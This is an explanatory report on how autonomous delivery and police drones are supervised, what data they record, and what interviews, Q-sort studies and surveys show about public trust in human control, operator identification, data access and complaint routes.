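# Human control and data transparency in autonomous drones, and how they affect public trust

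## How a self-flying drone is supervised and what it records

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software plans and flies the route. Delivery companies use them to carry groceries and blood samples, and police departments send them to emergency calls. A person on the ground is responsible for each flight, but that person may sit in another state, watch a map instead of the aircraft, and supervise a dozen other drones at the same time. People below can't see this supervision, and they tend to ask whether a human can step in when something goes wrong and who can see what the drone has recorded.

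Companies and regulators use "pilot" for two different jobs. A remote pilot is responsible for a flight and can command the aircraft. A remote supervisor watches one or more self-flying drones and can give only a few commands, such as hold, return or land. The operator is the organisation that runs the service and is accountable for it. Most of the flights discussed here go beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning nobody responsible for the drone can see it directly.

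### A delivery flight and a police flight

Wing, a delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flies a 5.3 kg aircraft that carries about a kilogram. In an example from Wing (2021), the drone flies 7 km to a customer's house at close to 110 km/h, slows to a hover, descends to about 7 metres above the ground and lowers the package on a winch. The package comes off its hook, and the drone flies back and lands on a charging pad. Nobody operates the controls during the delivery. Wing explains elsewhere that software plans the route using local weather, terrain, airspace maps and the movements of other drones, and that the aircraft checks its own condition on the way.

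Blanks writes in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that Wing's pilots oversee whole service areas from a control room, watch the weather and other air traffic, and respond to alerts. They have no joystick, and nobody receives live camera video. Gizmodo reported that the pilots see each drone's GPS position on a map. If someone has to physically handle a drone, a local ground crew goes to it.

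UPS Flight Forward, the parcel company's drone arm, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, for permission to move its pilots to a remote centre in Kentucky. The FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023) sets out the company's account of what those pilots can order a drone to do. The aircraft, a quadcopter called the Matternet M2, follows a route that UPS has loaded in advance and that the crew cannot alter. The pilot has four commands: Hold, Reverse Course, Resume and Emergency Land. When a ground radar detects another aircraft nearby, an icon turns yellow and the pilot hears "caution, caution". If the system projects that the two will pass within 250 feet vertically and 2,000 feet horizontally, the icon turns red, the warning changes, and the pilot must act. The pilot can stop the drone, back it up or land it, but cannot steer it around the other aircraft.

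People do more of the work in a police drone flight. In a drone as first responder programme, a police or fire department sends a drone to an emergency call before or instead of a crew. In the arrangement MITRE (2023) described, a teleoperator flew the drone and aimed its camera, often from headquarters, while a licensed pilot in command was responsible for safety and visual observers watched the sky for other aircraft.

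In newer systems, the drone launches from an automated dock and one pilot controls it from a web browser. According to the operator manual from Skydio (2026), a US maker whose drones many police departments fly, the pilot picks a point on a map and the drone flies there, with software routing it around buildings. The pilot watches live colour or thermal video and can stop or abort the flight, steer by keyboard or gamepad, send the drone back to its dock, or land it on the spot. A colleague can take over the flight from its livestream. Pilots can also switch off a geofence, a virtual boundary in the flight software, while the drone is in the air, unless an administrator has locked it.

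"A human is in charge" may mean that someone can see the street and has a working control stick, or that they have only dots on a map and four buttons. The law on who must be able to do what is also unsettled. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that Part 108, the FAA's planned general rule for BVLOS flight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

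### Levels of automation

The level of automation is the share of flying and deciding that software does. People who number these levels do not agree on the numbers. Stage 4 on Skydio's own scale, as DroneXL (2026) reported, is the move from one drone per pilot to several. In the survey by Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *UAVs Meet Agentic AI*, levels 4 and 5 mean that the aircraft adapts to its surroundings with minimal supervision, while at levels 1 and 2 a human remains essential. A "level 4" drone could therefore be closely watched or hardly watched at all. For questions of trust it is more useful to sort flights by what a person can still do:

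1. **Hand-flown.** The pilot steers by remote control from take-off to landing.
2. **Assisted.** The pilot steers, and software steadies the aircraft and keeps it away from obstacles.
3. **Self-flying with full takeover.** Software flies the route, and the pilot can take the controls at any time. Skydio's police drones can work this way.
4. **Self-flying with limited commands.** A supervisor can hold, turn back or land the aircraft but cannot steer it. The UPS flights belong here.
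5. **No possible intervention.** Software flies, and no human command can change the flight.

Neither Skydio nor UPS intends to fly at the fifth level, but any drone operates at that level while its radio link is down.

### One person, many aircraft

Engineers say a person is "in the loop" if they must approve or carry out each action, and "on the loop" if they watch and step in only for exceptions. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of 47 specialists, describes how staffing changes as operators move from the first role to the second. One operator per drone (1:1) becomes one operator with many (1:N), and then a team that shares a fleet (m:N). The report gives the hypothetical example of one person supervising fifty delivery drones.

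Delivery companies have already passed that figure on paper. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026) lists 32 aircraft per pilot under the US rules for air carriers, 100 under the US rules for small drones, and 50 in Australia. Police ratios are far lower, with a maximum of four drones per pilot according to Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*. The difference makes sense because a police pilot has to follow what is happening on the ground as well as the aircraft.

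If a supervisor divided each minute evenly among the drones, each would get 15 seconds in a fleet of 4 and 0.6 seconds in a fleet of 100. Supervisors of fleets as large as 100 instead wait for alerts, which becomes a problem when a second alert arrives while they are handling the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each drone raises an average of one alert per ten hours of flight, at random, and that each alert takes 40 seconds to handle. With N drones flying, there are on average N/10 alerts an hour, and the chance that another arrives during the 40 seconds spent on one alert is 1 − e^(−N/900).

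| Drones per supervisor | Seconds per drone per minute | Alerts per hour | Chance of a second alert during the first | One such overlap every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.4 | 0.4% | 560 hours |
| 32 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.5% | 9 hours |
| 100 | 0.6 | 10 | 10.5% | 1 hour |

Going from 32 drones to 100 roughly triples the fleet but multiplies overlapping alerts by about nine, because there are more alerts and each is more likely to coincide with another. When two arrive together, the supervisor has to choose one, and the other drone waits 40 seconds. At Wing's cruising speed of 104 km/h, it travels more than a kilometre in that time unless its software has already put it into a hold. The estimate also assumes that alerts occur at random times, which is generous, because a thunderstorm or mobile network failure could set off alerts on half the fleet at once.

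There is little direct evidence on how many drones one person can manage. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues showed videos of simulated deliveries to ten people who held a drone licence or had at least ten hours' flying experience. Each watched one set with 6 drones and one with 12. Average workload scores rose from 8.8 to 10.3, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). This result does not show that twelve drones are as easy to manage as six, because the sample was tiny and the participants watched instead of working. Some participants thought six was already too many, and one put the cutoff at four.

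Makers answer that the software takes over the routine flying. In *Multi-Drone Operations*, written for Skydio, Charlton rejects having one person hand-fly several aircraft and proposes narrower uses, such as launching a second drone to relieve one whose battery is running down. Charlton reports that Skydio's software had kept drones apart more than 4,500 times by February 2026, with no reported failures. This is the company's own count, and it covers only collisions between drones, one of several problems a supervisor might face. Charlton also concedes that permission to fly several drones does not by itself make a department's operations safe.

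Butler and colleagues worry more about the moment of takeover. Supervisors miss important information when the screen shows too much data and learn of problems late when it shows too little. A supervisor who then takes control needs time to understand the situation, and until then neither the supervisor nor the software has all the relevant information. A takeover button is therefore less useful if the supervisor has been watching another aircraft.

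### When the link fails

A lost link is the loss of the radio or mobile connection between a drone and the people supervising it. The connection carries the pilot's commands, so without it the pilot can no longer hold, steer or land the drone. The drone instead follows one of four kinds of instructions that someone set before take-off.

- **Hold.** The drone hovers and waits for the connection to come back. On an older Skydio model, the X2, an operator could switch off the automatic return, and the aircraft would then hover until its battery ran low and land.
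- **Return.** This is the default on Skydio's current X10. The drone waits 10 seconds, or up to 180 if the operator prefers, and flies back.
- **Land.** UPS told the FAA that if the link goes because the aircraft's main flight computer has failed, the Matternet drone heads for the nearest safety zone on its route and lands there.
- **End the flight.** The same aircraft releases a parachute if it leaves its safe flight limits or breaches its geofence. The parachute system has its own battery and needs no order from the ground.

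A long hover after the link drops gives it time to recover but uses up battery, and a return is only as safe as the path home. If an X10 also loses GPS, it navigates by its cameras. If camera navigation fails too, it uses air pressure to hold its height and, by default, begins an emergency landing after five seconds without joystick input, which the pilot cannot supply while the link is down.

Problems on the ground can also break a drone's connection. The US Department of the Interior, in *Handheld Radio Interference* (2026), warned its crews not to use radios within 12 inches of the X10's hand-held controller, because interference can disable the controller, cut the connection and trigger an automatic return. To guard against faults at its own end, the UPS centre planned fibre, cable and mobile connections, and a backup control station in case the main software failed. These measures don't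 help if the drone's own radio stops working. In an older exemption, the FAA noted an airline pilots' union's view that link failures are among the most common drone failures. The FAA required the operator to restore the link, recover or land the aircraft at once, or end the flight.

### What a flight leaves on record

A flight can produce a flight log, video and photographs, sometimes audio, and a radio broadcast called Remote ID. Skydio's dock system is an example of how widely copies of this data can spread.

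| Record | What it holds | Where a copy may sit |
|---|---|---|
| Flight log | Position, speed, battery level, pilot, launch time, duration, alerts | Memory card in the aircraft; the operator's account in the vendor's cloud; the manufacturer, if the operator uploads a support log |
| Video, photographs and any audio | What the camera or microphone picked up | Memory card in the aircraft; the cloud account; a police evidence system such as Axon Evidence; anyone who downloads from a shared link |
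| Remote ID broadcast | Identifier, position, altitude, location of the control station or take-off point | Any receiver in range that saves the signal |
| Registration | The owner's identity | The aviation authority |

Skydio is both manufacturer and cloud vendor, so two of these places belong to one company. Other operations split the roles among several companies. In the UPS flights, UPS is the operator, Matternet supplies the aircraft and control software, and Raytheon supplies the radar, so a resident who asks "the drone company" for a recording may be asking the wrong one. According to Skydio, customers can also invite its support staff into their accounts for a limited time, and even read-only access lets the staff play back media and see the flight history.

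Wing says that nobody receives a live feed from its drones, but the drones could still store images for navigation or later checks. Stored records are of little use to outsiders who cannot verify them. Records are auditable if someone outside the operator can check what the drone recorded, who opened the file and when anyone deleted it. In Skydio's cloud, staff with an ordinary data-viewing role can delete media. Butler and colleagues found that drones generally lack the standard logs and tamper-evident recorders that investigators need after an incident.

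### What a bystander can learn from Remote ID

Remote ID is the only record the public can receive during the flight. According to the FAA's *Remote Identification of Drones*, the drone broadcasts its identity and location over a radio signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A drone with built-in equipment also broadcasts the location of its control station, while one with an add-on module broadcasts its take-off point instead and must stay within its pilot's sight. The message also includes altitude, speed, time and whether the aircraft is in an emergency, and most smartphones within range can receive it.

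A bystander with a suitable app can therefore learn that a drone is overhead and roughly where its pilot is or where it took off. The broadcast contains no name or address. Only the FAA and law enforcement can match the identifier to a registration, and police can request the owner's identity from the FAA. The agency also plans to offer a Session ID, which would hide the drone's serial number from the public but still let authorities trace it.

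The message does not include the purpose of the flight, whether a camera is recording, or how many other aircraft the pilot is watching. The control station's location was more informative when the pilot stood in a nearby field. If the drone flies from a dock, that location may be an operations centre in another city. Someone who checks an hour later will receive nothing, because the signal is available only while the drone is flying nearby.

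### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Researchers on automation most often use the definition of trust that Lee and See (2004) gave in *Trust in Automation*, which is a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See had in mind people who decide whether to rely on a machine. A bystander is vulnerable without having made that choice, and mostly wants not to be hit, filmed or disturbed.

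Perceived trustworthiness is how far people judge a drone or its operator to deserve trust. Actual trustworthiness is how safe the aircraft is and how honest the operator is. The two can differ in either direction. A well-run service may fly for years over residents who suspect it of filming their gardens, while a drone that flies smoothly every day may have a badly chosen lost-link setting that nobody has noticed. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Telling people that a human is watching could raise their trust without making the flight any safer if that person is supervising a hundred aircraft at once.

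Acceptance means being willing to use drones or tolerate them overhead, and it can exist without trust. For example, someone who needs medicine quickly may order it by drone while doubting everything the operator says about data. It's also possible to trust the operator completely and still object to the noise.

It also matters whose trust a study measures. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants who trusted the automation more were more willing to let it handle the en-route, delivery and return stages, while their workload scores did not predict this preference. These participants had flying experience and judged the system as supervisors. Residents under the flight path have no control to hand over and usually have much less information on which to base their trust.

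## What residents, experts and bystanders ask for in interviews and field trials

To learn what would earn residents' trust, researchers usually start by asking them in interviews, focus groups and occasionally after a live demonstration. People can then explain their worries and raise ones a questionnaire might have left out. The groups are usually small and rarely random, so these methods can't show how many people share a worry.

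People in these studies asked for four things: a human who can intervene in the flight, an operator whom outsiders can identify, stored data that someone can check, and a way to complain. The evidence for these demands is uneven. Members of the public asked most insistently who was operating a drone and said much less about human intervention.

### Who is flying it

The Department for Transport's *Public dialogue on drone use in the UK* (2016) involved the longest discussions. The department and its partners hired a research firm, TNS BMRB, to run workshops in Aberystwyth, Manchester, Stirling, Salisbury and Newry. 118 people attended three rounds between December 2015 and February 2016, about 14 hours each. In the first round they described what they already thought of drones. Most had thought little about them, and their views were mostly bad. In the second they handled drones and questioned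 the people who flew them. In the third they ranked their concerns and drafted a plan for dealing with them, which visiting experts then challenged.

By the end, participants' highest-priority concern was the anonymity of whoever was flying the drone. They said a stranger could film them without asking, and they would have no way to find out why. They also said that if the pilot couldn't be traced, nobody could enforce the rules and nobody would pay if the drone hurt someone. Several contrasted drones with closed-circuit television (CCTV), where the camera stays in one place and a sign gives contact details.

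Participants mainly wanted drones to be registered, as cars are. They continued to support this, especially in Salisbury, when experts objected to the cost and the burden on drone users. They also recognised that a register would not help someone in their garden identify a drone overhead, and some proposed an app like those that identify passing airliners. Remote ID now provides part of this, but its public signal does not include the operator's name or the purpose of the flight.

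Participants in *'You Wouldn't have Your Granny Using Them'* (Boucher, 2015) raised the same question with less prompting. Boucher, a researcher at the European Commission, wanted to test an industry belief that people dislike civil drones because they picture military "killing machines". Three groups in Manchester and one in Milan, each with around eight people, met for two hours in September 2014. They learned the subject only after the session had started. Few mentioned military drones, and those who discussed them mostly approved of them.

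One participant was bothered that a drone could follow them and they couldn't ask it anything. You could stop a police officer and talk, this person said, but with a drone you wouldn't know "who's controlling it, what they're controlling it for". Another asked who was in control because a child might fly the drone into someone's head. In these groups, "control" mostly meant who was flying the drone, whether that person was competent and what they intended, and hardly anyone asked whether a human could override the software.

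Both sets of participants worried most about private individuals. Boucher's groups largely accepted drones flown by the police, the military and other regulated bodies, but strongly opposed hobby flying. Many also dismissed parcel delivery as frivolous. Participants in the Department for Transport workshops assumed that companies trained their staff and had expensive equipment and a reputation to protect. The demand for identification therefore came largely from fear of untraceable hobbyists, and it may be weaker for a delivery company with a logo on its aircraft. But participants still wanted companies and public bodies to explain their flights, and people in Newry were more suspicious of police and military drones than people elsewhere, which they attributed to Northern Ireland's history.

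People who work with drones also think it matters who operates them. For *Trusting the Sky!*, Wang (2025) interviewed 25 specialists from Swiss companies, public bodies and universities about how they believed the public saw urban drones. This is second-hand evidence about residents, but it shows what specialists expect them to want. Interviewees thought people would trust a drone from the Swiss Federal Railways or a well-known supermarket chain more readily than one from an unfamiliar firm. One said staff always wore company jackets so that anyone could see what they were doing. Another admitted to being frightened by drones when no person was visible behind them.

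### Whether a person can step in

Nobody raised the growing autonomy of drones at the start of the Department for Transport workshops. After learning more, some participants in Aberystwyth, Manchester and Salisbury became uneasy about machines "making decisions for themselves", and a man in Salisbury worried about losing the human link in decisions. The report describes these concerns as vague and places them among the lower priorities.

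Participants cared about what a drone would do when something went wrong. Many had imagined it dropping out of the sky when its battery ran down or its link failed. It reassured them to learn that some drones land slowly or fly home on their own, although some asked how a returning drone would avoid obstacles. A dependable automatic response may therefore provide part of what people want when they ask for human control.

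Evidence from Zanzibar also suggests that people can trust a drone without believing that someone is steering it. In *Conditional trust*, Hardy, Proctor and colleagues (2022) studied three rural communities before a malaria programme began using drones to map mosquito breeding sites. They consulted 778 people through questionnaires, interviews and focus groups, with men and women taking part separately. About 60% of participants came from women's groups, and 59% of respondents had never heard of drones.

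Most participants (76%) said that most drones in use could fly with no human controller at all. Yet 89% trusted researchers to fly drones safely, and 71% said they would feel excited to see one over their village. If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 65% must have held both views. One participant explained this trust by saying that the government had given permission. Participants seem to have relied on confidence in the authorities, where people elsewhere might rely on confidence in a remote pilot. The drones' obvious purpose may also have helped, as 65% linked their support mainly to the benefits.

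The Swiss specialists disagreed, or at least gave different answers to different questions. In Wang's interviews, one said that pilots could in principle monitor an airliner's autopilot from the ground, but that passengers trust the aircraft more with somebody in the cockpit. Wang also reports the view that people fear a technology less when they know a human is involved, even if that human does nothing to lower the risk. In Lee and See's terms, such trust is poorly calibrated.

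Wang, Mutzner and Blanchet (2025), in *‘We Need Time…’*, surveyed 117 Swiss drone specialists, asking which level of automation they thought best for each of several uses. The interviewees later came from this group.

| Use of the drone | Level of automation the specialists leaned towards |
|---|---|
| Monitoring protests | A human pilot, preferably with the drone in sight, or at least observers watching the flight |
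| Finding victims | Flight beyond visual line of sight, with a human in control |
| Finding fawns, mapping land | More automation and less human oversight |
| Measuring air quality and temperature | Full automation |

The pattern reflects how much the drone could affect the people below. Footage of a protest can identify someone, and the pilot may have to decide whether to film at all. An air-quality sensor collects no personal data, so a human has little to judge apart from the safety of the flight.

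The same survey contains the best evidence against making human control the centre of the debate. In it, 88 respondents ranked eight factors by their importance for public acceptance, with 1 as the highest. Safety came first with an average rank of 2.59, followed by the purpose of the flight (3.42) and privacy (3.61). Human control came seventh at 5.8, ahead of only the drone's design. Respondents may have treated human control as a means to safety, and so ranked it low even if they thought it important. They may also trust software that they help to build. Wang and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, and 60 of the 70 respondents who gave their gender were men, so the ranking is a poor substitute for asking residents, although nothing in the public workshops contradicts it.

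### What happens to the recordings

When people talked about data, they mainly asked why someone was collecting it and where it would end up. Participants in the Department for Transport workshops disliked the idea of a company using footage to choose which houses to target with advertising. They were also uncomfortable with councils and other public bodies acting on "incidental findings", meaning things a drone happens to record while flying for another reason. In Manchester, people asked who would have access to footage from public agencies, and some worried about police use of facial recognition.

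Boucher's participants proposed a blunter solution, which was to restrict what drones could record. For example, a remote pilot might be allowed to use live video to navigate but not to save it. This would prevent most later misuse, but it would also remove evidence that a resident might need in a dispute, such as footage showing that the camera had been pointing into a bedroom. A flight log without video would still show where the drone had been, though perhaps not what had been in its camera's view.

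More visible information may not always help. Several participants in the same groups felt that CCTV had taken their privacy long ago, and said they would rather not be reminded of it. They wanted drones to be silent or out of sight. Only the British groups expressed this resignation about cameras. Some policy proposals would make filming drones flash lights or sound a warning, and Boucher argues that these signals could make people feel more intruded upon even if the drones recorded no more than before. The participants' views are a reason to distinguish information that people can look up from signals that they cannot escape.

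Participants wanted to know who sees the data and whether anyone reuses it. The published accounts don't mention anyone asking for access logs, deletion records or an independent audit, which is unsurprising because residents have little way of knowing where a drone's recordings are stored. The proposal to make drone data auditable comes from researchers and engineers. It is a reasonable response to the participants' questions, since an operator's own assurance can't fully answer either one.

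### Notice beforehand and somewhere to complain

Knowing who flew a drone is of limited use if nobody acts on the information. Participants in the Department for Transport workshops weren't sure whether to complain to the police, the Civil Aviation Authority (the UK's aviation regulator) or some other body, or what response to expect. A woman in Stirling thought the police would dismiss her as "paranoid" if she reported a drone photographing her garden. Another woman, in Salisbury, said she would ring the police and expect them to be able to find out who was responsible. People in Manchester doubted that anyone would have the money to enforce the rules, even if every user were registered.

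One of Wang's interviewees wanted a channel for complaints but expected that catching offenders would be difficult. Another said that their own organisation had written to everyone living under a planned route, telling them who would be flying over their homes and giving a telephone number and email address. The letter gave residents notice and a way to complain without requiring any new technology.

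In Zanzibar, people placed more weight on what happened before the flight. Hardy and colleagues found that 91% of respondents wanted notice, and most thought permission should come from the Sheha, the head of the smallest unit of local government. The researchers drew up a plan of demonstrations, information sheets and meetings, with local committees to meet every two or three months. The study and plan together cost US$24,411. The researchers recommend this kind of engagement for every drone programme, whatever its purpose, but their evidence from one malaria project doesn't support so broad a recommendation. They also did not test whether the plan kept people's trust once the drones were flying.

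### Who decides whether drones come at all

Asking a local leader's permission assumes that the community could say no. In *Delivery Drone Dilemmas*, Marsden, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined how much people in Britain want that kind of say over delivery drones. They used a Q-sort, which groups people by how they rank a set of statements.

1. The researchers gather claims from a public debate and turn them into short statements. Here they used seven government reports and two academic papers, and ended with 40 statements, some favourable to drones and some not.
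2. Each participant sorts the statements into "agree", "disagree" and "neutral", then places every one on a grid that runs from most disagreement to most agreement. The grid has few places at its ends, so participants have to decide what matters most to them.
3. Software compares the finished grids and looks for groups of people who arranged the statements in a similar way.
4. For each group the researchers calculate a typical ranking, read it as a whole and give the viewpoint a name.

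The comparison in the third step is a correlation. The published rankings for the public have 25 statements, with one place at each end (+4 and −4) and five in the middle (0). Everyone fills the same places, so the squares of the scores always add up to 100. To compare two people, researchers multiply their scores for each statement, add up the products and divide by 100. Identical rankings give 1, exact opposites give −1, and unrelated rankings give something near 0. Principal component analysis then finds a few underlying rankings that account for most of the similarities.

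Positions on the grid are relative. Somebody who agreed with all 25 statements would still have to put one at the bottom, so a Q-sort measures people's priorities but gives little information about how strongly they feel.

The 53 professionals worked on transport, planning or logistics, mostly in government and consultancies. They sorted all 40 statements between December 2022 and June 2023. The 610 members of the public lived in Coventry, parts of Cornwall, or Bournemouth and its surroundings, and sorted the shorter set of 25. Five viewpoints emerged among the professionals and six among the public in each place. The public viewpoints below are from Coventry.

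| Group | Viewpoint | Main position |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | What is the question? | Settle a national plan for deliveries before deciding whether drones are needed |
| Professionals | Drone advocates | Regulate faster, with little involvement of councils or the public |
| Professionals | Drones are a problem | Delivery drones are unwelcome, and government should not promote them |
| Professionals | Drones are coming, so do it right | Hold trials, plan responsibly and perhaps restrict flying hours |
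| Professionals | Just the details | Drones are inevitable, but limit flights over schools and homes |
| Public | Drone sceptics | Limit where drones fly, because of privacy, terrorism and wildlife |
| Public | Drone positive | Let businesses decide whether drones are useful |
| Public | Tranquillity matters | Protect homes, schools and quiet places from overflight |
| Public | Libertarian accepters | Don't ask the public, and give councils little say |
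| Public | Maybe elsewhere | Use drones in rural areas, within limits, and keep them out of busy towns |
| Public | Slowly slowly | Fund trials, and let government and councils manage the introduction |

The sceptics were the largest group in all three places, making up 262 of the 610 people overall (43%). The next largest viewpoint in each place was held by no more than 16 people. Another 202 people had rankings that fitted none of the six viewpoints. The researchers found little of the contrast they had expected between town and country.

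Sceptics and supporters among the public had more in common than their names suggest. Their typical rankings in Coventry have a correlation of 0.34 by the calculation above. Both groups put separate treatment for emergency services at the top. Both also wanted fixed delivery hours and a role for the local council, rating each +2. They disagreed about whether towns are too busy for drones, whether public money should pay for trials and whether companies should decide if drones are useful.

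The public and the professionals differed most clearly over who gets to decide. Members of the public who liked drones still wanted their council involved, while the professional advocates were neutral, scoring it 0. The advocates also placed the statement that the public "cannot understand" how delivery drones will affect them near the top of their grid, at +3, whereas drone-positive members of the public placed it at −3. The advocates' group included people who worked in the drone industry or were promoting local trials, so the people closest to introducing the service were among the least inclined to consult those living under it.

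The public was also divided over whether it should be asked if delivery drones are desirable. The libertarian accepters strongly agreed that nobody should ask, and three other small groups leaned the same way. The sceptics and the "slowly slowly" group disagreed.

Marsden and colleagues conclude that sceptics worried about privacy, terrorism and the environment dominated the public sample, with no parallel among the professionals. The gap on privacy seems narrower in their scores. The public sceptics put the claim that drone cameras are "not a significant privacy issue" at the bottom of their grid, but it was also within two steps of the bottom in three of the five professional viewpoints. The advocates differed by placing it in the middle.

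The study's evidence on control is about permission and local limits, not control during a flight. Automation and data were among the eleven themes the researchers started with, but none of the final 40 statements covers whether a person can take over a drone or who may see its recordings.

### A staged robbery with a police drone

Most of these people judged drones from descriptions, pictures or a machine on a table. For *Moving beyond privacy and airspace safety*, Dolata and Schwabe (2023) wanted to hear from people who had just watched the police use one. Witnesses to real crimes may be traumatised, and few police operations of this kind had involved drones, so the researchers worked with a Swiss police department to stage a bank robbery at a training site in July 2021.

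The 52 participants knew they were helping to test a new police method, but not that there would be a robbery or a drone. They waited in a mock town square and worked on small tasks, such as finding out whether two of them had friends or hobbies in common, so that they would be distracted, as people are on a real street. Then an actor playing the robber set off an alarm and ran.

Twenty seconds later, a command centre about 20 km away sent out a drone and two police units. The drone took off from a base 800 metres away and followed the robber while officers at the command centre watched its video. An armed patrol secured the scene and moved bystanders to safety, and a second unit searched for the robber. Participants could respond however they liked. The team ran the exercise four times over two days with different people, and the robber escaped from the training site in two of the runs.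 After each run, the participants discussed their experience in a recorded group interview.

Trained police pilots flew the drone, following a strict protocol to imitate self-flying behaviour, and they could have changed its course at any moment. The trial therefore shows how people react to a police drone that seems to act by itself in a realistic emergency, but not how they would react to one that nobody could stop.

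Dolata and Schwabe sorted the participants' worries into twelve categories, covering the technology, how police operated it, society and regulation. Many of the worries fell outside airspace safety and privacy, the two subjects that dominate drone law. To interpret these, they used organisational justice, a theory first developed to explain when employees feel fairly treated by an employer. The theory distinguishes three kinds of fairness.

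- **Distributive justice** is about outcomes: who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens.
- **Procedural justice** is about decisions: whether they are impartial, and whether the people affected can voice their concerns.
- **Interactional justice** is about treatment: whether people receive respect and a truthful, timely explanation.

The staged robbery illustrates why safety and privacy might not be enough. Even if the drone never came near anyone and blurred every face except the robber's, a bystander could resent it for hovering overhead with no explanation, or suspect that the police would launch one more readily over a poor district than a rich one. The same person may also want the robber caught. Dolata and Schwabe describe bystanders as facing this dilemma between the advantages of police drones and the justice of using them.

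They also had a practical reason for choosing this theory. Police depend on witnesses to follow instructions and give evidence, and earlier research on policing had found that people cooperate more when they think officers treat them fairly. A drone that helps catch a robber could still leave the police worse off if it makes witnesses less willing to talk.

The resulting guidelines cover all three kinds of justice and are meant to add to existing drone rules. Their general principle is that police drones should promote fair treatment as well as efficiency and safety. A police force that applied it would have to explain its flights to the people below, use the same criteria for launching in every neighbourhood and give those affected a way to object. The evidence for the principle is suggestive. The theory connecting the participants' worries came from the researchers. No group watched the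 same robbery without a drone, or with an officer explaining the drone, so the trial can't show that fairer treatment would have made people more accepting.

### How well the four demands are supported

Members of the public made some of the four demands explicitly. Researchers or industry specialists proposed others as solutions to problems the public had raised.

| Demand | What members of the public said | What specialists reported or researchers inferred |
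|---|---|---|
| A human who can intervene | Some people in the Department for Transport workshops disliked drones making their own decisions, but gave this low priority | Wang's interviewees thought a human presence reassures people; specialists surveyed by Wang and colleagues wanted human control over protests and in searches for victims |
| An operator whom outsiders can identify | Top priority in the Department for Transport workshops; a recurring question in Boucher's groups | Wang's interviewees thought that a familiar, visible operator earns more trust |
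| Stored data that someone can check | Department for Transport participants asked about purpose, access and reuse; Boucher's wanted limits on saving video | The need for access logs and outside checks is an inference from these questions |
| A route to complaint | Department for Transport participants asked whom to contact and what would happen next | Wang's interviewees wanted a complaints channel; for Dolata and Schwabe, a chance to voice concerns is part of procedural justice |

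Identification has the firmest support, followed by a way to complain. Support for human intervention comes more from specialists than from residents. Residents may take it for granted, since most participants in the British workshops pictured a drone as something a person flies by remote control. The workshops took place a decade ago, before police departments had drones that launch from automated docks, and the same people might rank intervention higher today.

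The four demands also leave out a say before the drone takes off, which neither a takeover button nor a complaints line can provide. People in Zanzibar wanted notice and local permission, and the largest group in the British Q-sort wanted a right to limit flights over their homes.

### Do moderated groups exaggerate worry?

A sceptic might say that focus groups produce the anxiety they claim to find. A moderator asks people who have barely thought about drones to discuss them for hours. Someone mentions a peeping neighbour, others join in, and by the end the participants are alarmed about something that hadn't worried them the day before.

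Some evidence supports this. In the Department for Transport workshops, participants became much more worried about privacy after hearing about thermal sensors that could reveal how many people lived at an address. The organisers also showed them news stories about a toddler's eye injury and about drones near airports. Boucher gave participants official texts that compared the growth of drones to the growth of the internet, and found that this encouraged them to imagine skies full of drones.

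Participants in the Department for Transport workshops discussed drones the longest, and they became more positive as they learned about rescue work and met people who flew drones for a living. This suggests that discussion does not mainly cause worry. Boucher avoided prompting participants about privacy, but some raised it among their first impressions, before receiving any detailed information. In the study by Marsden and colleagues, members of the public sorted statements online without a moderator, typically in about six minutes, and sceptics were still the largest group.

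None of these replies is complete. The police officers and commercial drone users at the government workshops had every reason to be reassuring. The Q-sort presented terrorism and camera privacy to people who might not have thought of either. In Zanzibar, the project asking the questions had promised to fight malaria, which probably made the answers more favourable. Wang adds that specialists may view the public too pessimistically because they hear mostly from people who complain. The setting of a study can evidently shift opinion in either direction, so the strength of feeling in one group is a poor guide to feeling outside it.

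Over the 14 hours of the government workshops, participants became less worried about hacking, stalking and terrorism relative to other concerns, because they decided that criminals can misuse almost any technology. They still wanted to know who was flying a drone and whom to call about it, even after they had been reassured and had heard the experts' objections. If a moderator's prompting had been the only source of this concern, it would probably have faded too.

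## What surveys show about trust, privacy and safety concerns

Surveys can show how many people share the worries raised in interviews. In the largest European surveys, people leaned slightly in favour of civil drones but worried a good deal about privacy and criminal misuse. Researchers rarely asked whether a human should be able to intervene, who should be responsible for a flight or who may keep its recordings. Unusually, researchers who surveyed people in Singapore told them that the drones would fly without human intervention.

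### What worries people

Between March and May 2018, interviewers working for the German Aerospace Center (DLR), a national research body, questioned 832 people in Germany by telephone. They described drones as unmanned aircraft that look like small helicopters and told respondents to consider only civil uses. Of the respondents, 49% were rather positive about drones and 43% rather negative. Only about one eligible phone number in 25 led to a full interview, so people interested in drones may have been more likely to take part.

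Of the German respondents, 91% worried about criminal misuse, 86% about privacy and 53% about noise. Yet worry about noise distinguished supporters from opponents better than any other concern. Almost everyone worried about misuse, including supporters, so that worry is little help in predicting who will oppose drones.

DLR researchers repeated many of these questions in a larger online survey, reported in *Harmonized Skies* (Stolz, Papenfuß and colleagues, 2024). In April and May 2022, they surveyed 2,998 people aged 18 to 65 in Germany, the UK, Poland, Spain, the Czech Republic and Austria. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the average attitude was 4.99, ranging from 4.54 in Austria to 5.64 in Poland. Privacy and criminal misuse were again the biggest concerns, and noise was the smallest.

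The British answers show how much a list of concerns can affect the result, perhaps because some people worry about a risk only once a questionnaire mentions it. British respondents gave ten concerns chosen by the researchers an average rating of 4.96 out of 7, the highest of the six countries. But when they could write down worries in their own words, 34.5% said they had none, almost the highest share among the six.

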